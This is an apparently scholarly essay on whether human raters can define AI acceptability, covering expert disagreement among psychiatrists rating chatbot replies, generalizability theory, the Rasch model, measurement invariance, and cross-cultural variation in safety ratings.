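Lewis also worried about what his definition implies if people change. If "we" refers to whoever is alive at the time, and everyone came to value humiliating strangers, humiliation would become a value. We can avoid this by having "we" refer to people as they actually are now. Humiliation would then still be bad in that future, because we would judge it by our present dispositions. But people in that future could use the same method to reach the opposite conclusion. Lewis wrote that his theory does not quite make values depend on our dispositions in this way, but "comes too close for comfort".

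Developers face a practical version of this choice. Let $g_0$ be a population as it is today and $g_t$ the same population at a later time $t$. With $p_{ig}$ again as the approval rate and $\tau$ as the required share, the two definitions are

$$\text{fixed: } p_{i g_0} \geq \tau, \qquad \text{varying: } p_{i g_t} \geq \tau.$$

Suppose 40% of users approve of a flattering reply today, and 50% must approve for it to count as acceptable. After five years of flattering chatbots, 60% approve. The reply is now acceptable under the varying definition, so a company could meet the standard by changing its users instead of its product. The fixed definition prevents this. But if 80% of people accept a word today and only 30% do once they learn that it insults a minority, the fixed definition still counts the word as acceptable.

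Neither definition is right for every case, because only some changes of opinion are improvements. A developer can calculate both figures and, when they differ, find out why people changed their minds. The later judgment is better qualified in Hume's sense if they learned a relevant fact, but not if they only got used to the product.

### Which light is pure green

Suitable judges can disagree even about colour, which should be the easiest case for a definition that relies on them, since nearly everyone agrees that grass is green. People with normal colour vision disagree about which light is pure green, with no trace of blue or yellow. In *Color for Philosophers* (1988), C. L. Hardin discussed experiments in which their choices ranged from about 490 to 520 nanometres, although each person chose nearly the same wavelength every time.

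If one person sees pure green at 490 nanometres and another sees it at 520, the average of their choices is 505. Light at 505 looks slightly yellowish to the first person and slightly bluish to the second, so neither would call it pure green.

All these people have normal vision by the usual tests, so saying that the normal perceivers are right doesn't settle who is right. Ned Block made this point in *Sexism, Racism, Ageism and the Nature of Consciousness* (1999). When men mix red and green light to match an orange light, women tend to find the mixture too red or too green. Pigment in the eye also varies with age and skin colour. Block emphasised these groups deliberately, because calling one normal and the others defective would be sexism, racism or ageism. He was arguing against a theory of conscious experience, but the same facts are also a problem for anyone who defines pure green by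 what normal people see.

Choosing the people who are best at telling colours apart doesn't solve the problem either. Researchers can test this skill by asking people to arrange a set of coloured caps in order, but two people with perfect scores can still choose different lights as pure green. Their scores show that each can detect small differences, as Hume's wine tasters could, but not which of them has the boundary in the right place.

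Philosophers who define colours by how things look to observers can reply, as Jonathan Cohen argued in *The Red and the Real* (2009), that colours are relations between objects, perceivers and viewing conditions. On this account, a light can be pure green for one person and bluish green for another without either being mistaken. Cohen's view still lets us call grass green without naming a perceiver, because in ordinary conversation we have normal perceivers in mind and they agree about grass.

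The reply seems right, but it changes the role of "normal". The word now specifies which perceivers we mean without giving us a reason to prefer them, much as engineers could adopt a standard observer without claiming that its vision was better than anyone else's. If acceptability works similarly, we can expect qualified judges to agree that a chatbot must not encourage suicide. They may still disagree about less extreme responses, and their qualifications won't show which of them is right.

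### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested how far experts agree about such replies. The researchers wrote prompts in which imaginary users described symptoms of conditions such as depression, psychosis and ADHD, varying how severe the symptoms were and how openly users described them. Four AI models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) each answered 90 prompts, giving 360 replies.

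Three certified psychiatrists, with 4, 13 and 8 years of clinical experience, rated every reply without knowing which model had written it. They scored eight aspects of each reply from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), using written descriptions of each score. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales and discussing practice examples.

Jafari and colleagues measured how well the raters agreed using the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight aspects, and researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. The table gives the average scores for five of the aspects.

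| Aspect | Psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B | Psychiatrist C | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 |
| Severity of potential harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 |

The three psychiatrists may have disagreed partly because most replies scored well on safety, which left few large differences to agree on. But they agreed no better about correctness, the criterion closest to a question of fact, than about empathy.

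Among the types of risk, the psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts. Their scores lay on average 0.60 points from their shared mean for both, compared with 0.46 for ADHD, the lowest category. Jafari and colleagues emphasise that experts disagreed most where mistakes are most dangerous, naming suicide and self-harm, although hallucinations rank slightly higher than either in their data. The gap between suicide and ADHD is hard to explain by chance, but it is only about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale. Disagreement varied much more with which aspect of a reply the psychiatrists were judging.

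### The reasons they gave

In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different priority. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and tended to pass harmless replies even if they were of limited help. B cared most about empathy and practical next steps, because a user who finds a reply cold may close the chat and never seek help. C emphasised culture and circumstances, and thought that a reply suited to one community could be completely wrong for another.

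Their sharpest disagreement was over boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply explains what an AI system can and cannot do. C gave a high score only if the reply explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI, not a professional. Few replies did, and C gave 332 of the 360 a score of 2. A gave a high score if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that A scored 4.

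Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed because they held different clinical philosophies, not because they misunderstood the task. The interviews support this, but the scoring guide probably widened the gap between their scores. Under the guide, a reply rated 2 has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, while a reply rated 4 clearly states the AI's role and recommends professional care when needed. A reply that recommends a doctor but never mentions being an AI fits half of each description. Psychiatrist A seems to have given more weight to the recommendation, and Psychiatrist C to the missing disclaimer.

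Asking separately about the reminder and the recommendation would have brought the scores closer together. A and C might have agreed completely about what each reply contained, but they would still have disagreed about whether the reminder is necessary, and more careful reading can't resolve that disagreement.

The harm scores also fit the proposed philosophies less well than Jafari and colleagues suggest. They interpret C's high harm scores as a sign that C saw the most danger, but a 5 on their scale means no harm. If C used the scale as written, C saw the least danger, and would be strict about disclaimers and empathy but lenient about harm, instead of strict throughout.

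### Why the average matched nobody's view

Suppose A scores a reply 4 for boundaries and C scores it 2. The average is 3, which the scoring guide describes as a reply that has a partial disclaimer, such as "I'm not a doctor", but is still slightly too directive. As with the two choices of pure green, the average is calculated correctly but doesn't match either psychiatrist's judgment.

Adding more experts would not solve this problem. With 1,000 psychiatrists, a developer would know the profession's average score very precisely, but if half agreed with A and half with C, the average would still be 3. In Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing*, Jafari says that developers who average such scores steer their models "toward no one's ideal at all".

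This is a good objection to calling the average an expert opinion, but it doesn't show that averages are useless for training. If A doesn't mind reminders, both psychiatrists could give a reply that includes one a 4 or 5, and the average would correctly rank it above a reply without one. A compromise can also be reasonable even if it was nobody's first choice. Two people who want to spend £50 and £100 on a present may both be content with £75. The average is most misleading when neither side wants the midpoint, or when one group considers a change an improvement and another considers it a fault.

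Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to declare their approach before rating, then keeping the ratings from each approach separate. A developer could then report that a reply is acceptable to psychiatrists who put avoiding harm first but not to those who require an explicit reminder. This claim is still indexed to a particular population, even though everyone in that population is an expert.

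### How much three experts can show

One panel is enough to refute the claim that training and a shared scoring guide always produce agreement, but not to show how often they fail. Jafari and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof and call for other panels to repeat it. All three psychiatrists trained in the United States. Each approach had only one representative, so C's demand for reminders might come from a culturally informed approach to psychiatry or just from C's personal opinion.

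Each psychiatrist also rated each reply only once, so the study didn't measure how consistent their individual ratings were over time. The interviews took place after the rating, so the psychiatrists may have given tidier reasons than they had at the time. Because no lay people rated the same replies, the study can't show whether expertise increases or reduces disagreement. Experts might disagree often but still less than lay people do.

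The researchers also polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a professional meeting, and Stanford reports that they split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness. This makes it less likely that three unusual people caused the result. But the account gives no figures for the split, and psychiatrists who attend a talk about disagreement are not a random sample of the profession.

Hume's defenders could reply that these three were not true judges of this task. They had practice treating patients they could see and question over months, but here they judged single replies to imaginary people. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that experience produces reliable intuitions only where situations follow regular patterns and people get good feedback on their judgments. Psychiatrists don't always have those conditions even in their own work.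 Jafari and colleagues cite a review that found clinicians' judgments of suicide risk were only slightly better than chance.

This reply is fair if its defenders name the missing qualification in advance. If they disqualify experts only after seeing them disagree, "suitable" again means "whatever it takes". A developer could, for example, select clinicians who had correctly predicted which chatbot users would later seek help. Those clinicians might well agree more than these three did.

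Jafari and colleagues point out that strict disclaimers may drive away people who have no other support, while loose ones may lead users to mistake a chatbot for a therapist. Even if clinicians could predict exactly how many people each policy would harm, they could still disagree about which harm is worse.

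## How to tell a difference in standards from rater error

When one psychiatrist scores a chatbot's replies lower than two colleagues do, there are at least three possible reasons: that psychiatrist may be careless, may understand the question differently, or may expect more of a chatbot. All three can produce the same ratings, but a developer would want to remove carelessness from a baseline, reword a question that people read differently, and keep a real difference in standards.

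Researchers in educational testing have worked on this problem for decades, because examiners who mark the same essay often disagree. Their methods measure how much of the disagreement follows each pattern, such as one examiner being harsh on every essay, but someone still has to judge whether a pattern is an error.

### Splitting a rating into its sources

Generalizability theory is a method for measuring how much each source of variation contributes to a set of scores. Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser, Harinder Nanda and Nageswari Rajaratnam set it out in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), and Robert Brennan published a longer account in 2001. Older test theory divided a score into a true score and a single random error, but generalizability theory also separates that error by source, so a researcher can see whether it comes mainly from the raters, the questions or something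 else.

In *Generalizability Theory*, a short teaching module, Brennan (1992) gives the example of an investigator who measures how well students write and has to decide which raters to accept. She might accept any college instructor with a PhD in English, while another investigator might want high school teachers. Brennan calls the set of acceptable conditions a universe, and points out that one investigator's universe may be of little interest to another. For a human-rater baseline, this means choosing the target population of raters before calculating how reliable the baseline is.

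For AI outputs, the items take the place of the students, and the raters belong to groups such as countries. The rating that rater $r$ from group $g$ gives to item $i$ is

$$X_{igr} = \mu + \nu_i + \nu_g + \nu_{r(g)} + \nu_{ig} + \nu_{ir(g)}.$$

- $\mu$ is the overall mean.
- $\nu_i$ is the item effect, which is how far the item's average across all groups lies from the overall mean.
- $\nu_g$ is the group effect, or how generous the group is with all items.
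- $\nu_{r(g)}$ is the rater effect, or how generous this rater is compared with the rest of the group.
- $\nu_{ig}$ is the item-by-group effect. It is positive if the group likes this particular item more than the item and group effects would predict.
- $\nu_{ir(g)}$ is the residual, which combines the rater's personal reaction to the item with slips and other accidents.

Suppose the overall mean is 3 on a five-point scale, and a rater scores a blunt refusal. The refusal is unpopular across groups (−0.5). The rater comes from a generous group (+0.4) but is slightly strict for that group (−0.2). The group especially dislikes blunt refusals (−0.6), but this rater finds this one funny (+0.9). These five effects cancel out, so the rating is 3, the same as the overall mean.

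When many raters from several groups have scored the same items, a researcher can estimate the variance of each effect, meaning how much it differs from case to case, even though the effects can't be separated within a single rating. The item-by-group variance, $\sigma^2_{ig}$, is the part of the variation that comes from groups disagreeing about particular items.

### The ceiling for a single group

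Suppose a developer wants to rank items from least to most acceptable, using the average rating of $n_r$ raters in total, spread equally over $n_g$ groups. The generalizability coefficient for this ranking is

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_i}{\sigma^2_i + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{ig}}{n_g} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{n_r}},$$

where $\sigma^2_i$ is the item variance and $\sigma^2_e$ the residual variance. The coefficient runs from 0 to 1. It is roughly the correlation that the developer could expect between this panel's average ratings and those of a second panel of the same size, recruited from newly chosen groups.

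The table uses invented variances of 0.50 for items, 0.10 for item-by-group and 0.60 for the residual.

| Panel | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 10 raters from one group | 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.10 + 0.06) | 0.76 |
| 100 raters from one group | 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.10 + 0.006) | 0.83 |
| Unlimited raters from one group | 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.10) | 0.83 |
| 10 raters, two from each of five groups | 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.02 + 0.06) | 0.86 |

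Adding raters from one population doesn't reduce item-by-group variance, which falls only when raters come from more groups. In this example, ten raters from five groups give a more dependable ranking than any number of raters from one group.

The developer can't discover this problem from one group's ratings, because that group's particular likes and dislikes look like differences between the items themselves. The developer would estimate the item variance as 0.60 instead of 0.50, and with 100 raters the coefficient would seem to be 0.60 / 0.606, or 0.99. That figure correctly predicts how well another panel from the same group would agree, but not how well a panel from a different group would.

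The ceiling depends on how much groups really disagree about particular items. If the item-by-group variance were 0.01 instead of 0.10, the ceiling for one group would be 0.98, and recruiting a second group would hardly be worthwhile. People who think a few raters can represent everyone assume that this variance is small, which researchers can test by having several groups rate the same items.

Other kinds of data have similar limits. In Brennan's essay example, doubling the number of essay topics from three to six raises the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.82. The older theory predicts 0.85 because it treats all error as shrinking when topics are added, but extra topics don't reduce the error from raters ranking the students differently. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) derives a related result for training AI systems on people's preferences. With a fixed number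 of raters, some error remains however many examples each judges.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured such a ceiling using nine AI models as judges. They scored the answers that 42 AI systems gave to standard test questions. With a single judge, adding questions couldn't remove the variance that arises because judges favour different systems. This limited the coefficient to 0.60 on MT-Bench, a widely used set of questions. The ceiling rose to 0.80 without three judges that were included only to test the method, one of them deliberately weak, so it depended heavily on which judges Anand counted as acceptable.

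The limit almost disappeared, at 0.99, when the judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. But this introduced a different bias, as a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. If people behave similarly, a developer could reduce disagreement by asking raters to compare replies, though it would need more than comparisons to set a pass mark.

### Ranking replies and passing them

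The group and rater effects don't appear in the coefficient for ranking. If one group scores every item half a point lower than another, both groups still put the items in the same order. But if a reply needs an average of 3.5 to pass, half a point can decide the result. A pass mark therefore needs a different coefficient, which Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, calls the index of dependability:

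$$\Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_i}{\sigma^2_i + \dfrac{\sigma^2_g + \sigma^2_{ig}}{n_g} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_r + \sigma^2_e}{n_r}}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_g$ is the variance between groups in general generosity, and $\sigma^2_r$ is the variance between raters within a group. With values of 0.08 and 0.20, again invented, ten raters from one group give 0.66 instead of 0.76. A hundred raters from that group give 0.73, and ten raters spread over five groups give 0.81.

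The square root of the summed error terms gives the typical error in an item's average score. For ten raters from one group, it is 0.51 points. A reply whose true average across all groups is 3.5 would then score between about 3.0 and 4.0 two-thirds of the time, so one panel might pass it comfortably and another fail it. The typical error is still 0.43 points with 100 raters from one group, but it falls to 0.34 with ten raters spread across five groups.

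The trolley dilemmas are a real example of this difference. A large panel from one country would have ranked the dilemmas correctly for all 42 countries but misjudged how many people in other countries approved of each.

### Groups as a sample or as the whole

Both coefficients treat group as a random effect, which means that the groups in the study are considered a sample from a larger set. Group is a fixed effect if the researcher wants to know only about the groups in the study.

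If a developer sells a chatbot in only one country, that country's special likes and dislikes are part of what the baseline should measure. The item-by-group variance then counts as signal instead of error. With ten raters the coefficient becomes

$$\frac{0.50 + 0.10}{0.50 + 0.10 + 0.06} = 0.91.$$

The same ten people gave the same ratings, but the coefficient rose from 0.76 to 0.91 because the developer is claiming less. In Brennan's essay example, treating the three topics as fixed raises the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.88. Brennan warns that an investigator who does this can't logically draw conclusions about other topics.

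The psychologist Herbert H. Clark made this warning famous in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973). Suppose 50 people recognise 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs. The usual test treated the people as a sample but the words as fixed, so a significant result showed only that other people would probably also recognise those 20 nouns faster than those 20 verbs. Psychologists still drew conclusions about nouns and verbs in general. The result might have disappeared with different words, for instance if the original nouns happened to be unusually common.

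Clark recommended combining two tests. One, $F_1$, treats the people as a sample, and the other, $F_2$, treats the words as a sample. The combined figure is

$$\min F' = \frac{F_1 F_2}{F_1 + F_2}.$$

For a simple comparison in a study of moderate size, a value above about 4 is significant. If $F_1$ is 8 and $F_2$ is 5, each test is significant on its own, but the combined value is only 3.1. The psychologist could then claim that the result would hold for new people or for new words, but not for both at once. Yarkoni later made a version of this argument in his complaint about the single video of a bank robber.

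Jeroen Raaijmakers and his colleagues argued in 1999 that Clark's rule was too strict, because researchers often don't sample words at random. Schuurman (2011) summarises their argument in seminar slides: researchers who carefully match their lists of words, or rotate the words between conditions, remove much of the problem and can rely on $F_1$. This is reasonable for words, because a psychologist comparing nouns with verbs has no interest in how common the words are. It helps much less with groups of raters. A developer could match raters from two countries by age and education, but the baseline should record any remaining difference in their standards.

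Treating an effect as random doesn't make the cases studied a representative sample. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, studied 120 essays by 30 students of Chinese. They treated the types of writing task as fixed because every version of the exam would contain the same two types. They treated the raters as random, on the assumption that they represented a larger set of possible raters. But there were only two human raters, and the seven AI models that also scored the essays were deliberately chosen. The formulas still produce a result, but how well it applies to other raters depends on how well these few represent them.

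Researchers who make an indexed claim, such as "acceptable to US adults", treat the population as fixed. To make a claim about people in general, they have to treat the groups as random, so they need several groups chosen to represent the rest of humanity. They can't treat everything as fixed, because, as Brennan points out, if every repetition of a measurement used the same raters and the same questions, its error would be zero by definition, and no real measurement is that precise.

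### Dividing a budget between items and raters

After choosing the groups, a developer has to decide how many people should rate each item. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) reports a study of this choice by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology. The researchers built a simulator from real ratings of toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive language and job-related tweets. They varied the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and raters per item from 1 to 500, and checked how reliably each combination showed that two AI models differed.

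Most AI researchers use one to five raters per item, but Korn and Welty conclude that reliable results often need more than ten. About 1,000 ratings in total were enough for highly reproducible results if the researchers divided them well. Dividing them badly could give unreliable results even with more ratings.

The best split between items and raters depended on what the researchers were measuring. Adding items helped more when they only checked whether a model matched the majority verdict, but they needed more raters to capture the range of opinion about each item.

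The variances in the worked example help to explain this. Suppose a developer can afford 1,000 ratings from 1,000 different people, all from one group, and wants to estimate a chatbot's average score. Leaving aside the group and rater effects, the error variance for $N$ items with $K$ raters each is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_i}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{NK}.$$

The total number of ratings, $NK$, is always 1,000, so only the number of items affects the error in the average rating. The typical error is 0.03 points with 1,000 items and one rater each, and 0.07 with 100 items and ten raters each. But if the developer wants to know what people think of each particular reply, the typical error is 0.77 points with one rater and 0.24 with ten.

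This may be why earlier studies gave opposite advice. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that, with a fixed budget, rating many documents once each gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many twice each. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, also with a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could make results more reproducible than collecting fewer.

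Even ten raters may be too few when the same people rate many items. A simulation that ignores this treats a harsh rater's 50 scores as coming from 50 separate people. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) tracked each rater across items, the best number of raters for a set of chatbot safety conversations rose from 40 to 100 on one measure. For toxic comments, assigning a separate set of raters to each batch raised the best number from 9 to 20.

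Adding raters reduces the residual and rater terms but doesn't raise the highest coefficient a single group can reach. In the worked example, going from ten raters to fifteen in one group raises the coefficient for ranking from 0.76 to 0.78, while splitting the original ten across two groups raises it to 0.82.

### Harsh raters and the Rasch model

Instead of averaging out harsh raters, a researcher can estimate how harsh each one is and adjust the scores. The many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre developed in the 1980s from the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, does this for essays and other work that people score on a scale. It predicts how likely a rater is to choose one score over the score just below it:

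$$\log\frac{P_{icrk}}{P_{icr(k-1)}} = \theta_i - \delta_c - \rho_r - \tau_{rk}.$$

$P_{icrk}$ is the probability that rater $r$ gives output $i$ a score of $k$ on criterion $c$, such as coherence. The output's quality is $\theta_i$, the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion is $\delta_c$, and the rater's severity is $\rho_r$. The last term, $\tau_{rk}$, describes how the rater uses the scale, since some raters avoid the extremes.

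Suppose these quantities add up to 1 for a rater of average severity. The odds of the higher score over the lower one are then about 2.7 to 1, so a rater who gives one of those two scores will give the higher one 73% of the time. For a rater whose severity is greater by 1, the sum is 0 and the probability is 50%. The quality of the output is the same in both cases, and in the model, the difference comes from the rater.

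A researcher can tell harsh raters from poor outputs only if the raters have scored some of the same outputs. For the same reason, a developer who changes rater pools needs the new pool to rate some of the old outputs.

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the model to 6,312 ratings that OpenAI published with earlier research on summarising text. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including AI models trained in different ways, human writers, and a method that copied the first three sentences of the article.

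Agreement among the raters was poor to moderate, ranging from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute part of the low agreement to raters giving so many sevens, which left few differences to agree on. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also tended to stay in the middle of the scale.

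The correction changed the ranking. By raw averages, the best AI model was T5, followed by a model trained on human-written summaries of similar articles. After the correction, two models that OpenAI had trained with human feedback came first, ahead of both these models and the human writers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that developers who rely on raw averages may choose the wrong system.

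The evidence that raters differ in severity is stronger than the evidence for the new ranking. Most raters had scored all 19 summaries of each article they read, so a harsh rater should have lowered every source's average by a similar amount. The researchers also fitted a separate model for each source because they couldn't estimate one model for all of them. Scores from separate models can be compared only if they share a zero point, so part of the change in ranking may come from the method. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept.

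### Whether groups answer the same question

The Rasch model assumes that raters answer the same question and differ only in how strictly they answer it. For groups, this is part of a condition called measurement invariance, which holds when a question or scale measures the same thing in the same way in different groups. Let $\theta$ be how likely a rater thinks it is that a reply will injure someone. The question "Is this reply harmful?" is an invariant measure of that belief if

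$$P(\text{yes} \mid \theta, g) = P(\text{yes} \mid \theta)$$

for every group $g$. Two raters who hold the same belief about the danger should then be equally likely to say yes, whichever groups they belong to.

The word "harmful" could easily break this condition. Suppose raters in one group take it to mean "likely to cause injury", while those in another take it to include anything degrading or indecent. In each group, 90% call a reply that recommends a dangerous dose of a painkiller harmful, but 10% of the first group and 60% of the second say the same of a crude joke. Both groups might agree that the joke is indecent and that nobody will be injured by it, yet a researcher might conclude from these ratings that the second group has stricter standards.

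The researcher can check by asking narrower questions, such as "Could someone be injured by following this reply?" and "Is this reply indecent?" If the groups now agree, they had interpreted the word differently. If they still disagree about the risk of injury, they may have different beliefs about the facts. If they agree on both answers but disagree about whether a chatbot should ever make such a joke, they have different standards.

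Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, looked for differences of this kind between people and AI models. They used social media comments that more than 11,000 people had rated on ten questions, ranging from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. Nine AI models then answered the same questions about 5,990 of the comments.

The models and the people ranked the comments in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.92, but that correlation doesn't show whether they used the same thresholds for each question. Relative to the milder questions, the models needed a much more extreme comment than people did before they would say that it dehumanised someone or called for violence.

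The models also agreed well with one another about violence, but high agreement doesn't prove that a scale works. Their five answer options were out of order. "Strongly agree" didn't always require a more violent comment than "agree", although it should have. People can have the same trouble, and the researchers who built the collection merged the five answers about genocide into two after finding that the original options didn't work for human raters.

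Researchers testing for invariance have to assume that at least one question has the same position on the scale for both groups. They can measure how far apart two questions are for each group, but without this assumption they can't tell which question moved. Sachdeva and Boudol compared the two scales by lining them up at the question about the comment's general sentiment. If the models also understood that question differently, the other questions would seem to have moved by the wrong amounts.

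### What a correction cannot settle

Suppose 100 raters from each of two groups judge a reply acceptable or unacceptable, and 73% of the lenient group and 50% of the strict group accept it. If the strict group is stricter by the same amount with every reply, the Rasch model fits the ratings well. It gives the lenient group a severity of −0.5 and the strict group 0.5, and a rater of average severity would accept the reply 62% of the time, so the reply would pass if a company required 60% approval.

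This correction is sensible if the strict raters misread the instructions. If they simply expect more of a chatbot, the company has released a reply that half of them reject, and the 62% describes neither group. The ratings would be the same in both cases, so the model would fit them equally well. A researcher who uses the model to remove a group's strictness as error is assuming that the group does not have a different standard.

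In one real case, a psychiatrist wanted every reply to remind users that they were talking to an AI. The Rasch model would probably treat the psychiatrist as a severe rater and raise their scores to compensate. This correction would remove the requirement from the baseline even though no one had argued against it.

*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) distinguishes panels used to estimate a correct label from panels whose preferences are the standard. Researchers are right to correct for a doctor on the first kind of panel who sees tumours on every scan, but a strict rater on the second kind is not making the same error, because there is no correct label. Acceptability judgments often combine the two, because raters apply their own preferences about how much danger is tolerable to a reply whose danger is partly a question of fact.

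*Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* describes a model of racism judgments built on the opposite assumption. It sorts annotators into clusters with similar patterns of answers and gives each text a separate severity score for each cluster, so the same text can be mildly racist by one cluster's standard and severely racist by another's. This preserves disagreements that a single corrected score would hide, but it could also preserve mistakes. If 30 annotators misread the instructions in the same way, they might form a cluster, and their mistake would look like a different standard.

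A developer can narrow down the explanation for a disagreement by giving raters some of the same items again a month later. Careless raters will tend to contradict themselves, while raters with a stable standard will mostly repeat their verdicts. Raters who misunderstood the instructions may also repeat their verdicts, so the developer should explain the question again and ask raters for their reasons. If strict raters change their scores after the explanation, the gap was at least partly a misunderstanding. If they understand the question, know the relevant facts and still reject the reply, the developer has no statistical grounds for calling them wrong. Publishing each group's uncorrected approval rate beside the corrected score would let readers see whose judgments the correction had changed.

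## How much acceptability ratings differ between populations

Groups of raters usually differ only a little in average strictness, but they can reach opposite verdicts on particular outputs. Characteristics such as age, gender and country typically explain less than a tenth of the variation in ratings. Yet in one analysis of eight safety datasets, roughly one item in ten would pass as safe with a general pool of raters even though people from some cultures would call it unsafe. Whether a baseline holds for another population therefore depends heavily on which outputs it covers.

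### From two countries to twenty-one

To compare populations fairly, researchers need people from each to judge the same items. *DICES Dataset* (2023) presents an early collection of such judgements for chatbots, with safety ratings from a large and deliberately varied set of people. One part contains 990 conversations in which users tried to provoke a chatbot. Raters in the United States and India said whether they found the last reply in each unsafe for any reason, such as violence, bias or false claims. *SimBench* (2025) lists 173 raters for this part, but *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) lists 119.

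*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to 21 countries in eight regions, but with social media comments instead of AI outputs. Its 4,309 participants rated how offensive they found comments in English, on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Each person rated 40 of the 4,554 comments, and at least three people from every region rated each comment.

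An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023), reports large differences between countries. The average offensiveness score was above 1.2 in Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina but below 0.6 in China. People in WEIRD countries generally took less offence. The differences between regions remained after controlling for age, gender and socio-economic status. But the published test statistics imply that the eight regions account for only 2% to 3% of the variation in scores, so a rater's region is a poor guide to their score. A Chinese baseline would still be far more permissive than an Egyptian one.

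Davani and colleagues found that raters agreed with people from their own region hardly more than with people from other regions. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), agreement was 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and 0.09 to 0.11 between each region and the others.

PRISM, a 2024 project by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, had people from 75 countries rate their own conversations with chatbots. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) report in *PLURAL* that more than 65% of the participants were white and more than 40% came from Britain or the United States. Saakyan and colleagues found that raters' cultural background helped predict PRISM's safety ratings. But each conversation has only one rater, so a low score from a particular country could mean that people there are stricter or that they asked the chatbot harder questions. Kirk and colleagues compared the topics people raised in different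 places, but not how they rated safety.

Few other datasets allow any comparison between populations. Saakyan and colleagues searched 1,062 candidate records and found eight safety datasets that report both where raters come from and facts such as their age and gender.

### How little a rater's group explains

The best-known evidence that group membership matters little comes from Hu and Collier's *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024). They calculated how much of the variation in ten sets of ratings they could predict from facts about the raters, after allowing for differences between the texts. For comparison, they did the same for Americans' votes in the 2012 presidential election. The table gives some of their results.

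| Judgment | Raters | Variation explained by facts about the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability of everyday behaviour | Volunteers in 87 countries | 0.5% |
| Politeness of emails | US | 1.4% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | US | 2.9% |
| Acceptability of everyday behaviour | Mostly US | 9.7% |
| Toxicity of social media posts | US | 10.6% |
| Presidential vote in 2012 | US | 71.9% |

The paper's text gives the range for the ten datasets as 1.4% to 10.6%, but its table includes a figure of 0.5%. The figures for toxicity and voting are high partly because those datasets also record people's attitudes and habits, and demographics alone would probably explain less.

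*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports strong effects of race on politeness ratings, while Hu and Collier could explain only 1.4% of the variation in the same ratings. Both can be right, because an effect can be clear across 25,000 ratings and still predict individual ratings poorly. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement* also reports that demographics were only weakly related to safety ratings in DICES.

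In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 mostly borderline requests that a user might send to an AI system, from 0 (benign) to 100 (most harmful). Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation, or 6.9% when the researchers included combinations of traits. Features of the requests explained 27.3%. People with more experience of online abuse gave higher scores, while more educated, male and liberal raters gave lower ones. Race, religion, income and sexual orientation did not matter on their own.

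Even the 2.3% may be too high, because the 15,000 ratings came from only 100 people. In a sample that small, ten traits unrelated to strictness would explain about a tenth of the differences in people's general strictness by chance.

Saakyan and colleagues studied how much culture and demographics explain why some raters are stricter than others. They grouped countries into cultural zones using the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs and priorities. On average across the eight datasets, age, gender and ethnicity explained 5.3% of the differences in strictness between raters, and cultural zones explained 5.1%. Strictness is only one source of variation in ratings, so both percentages would be smaller as shares of the total variation.

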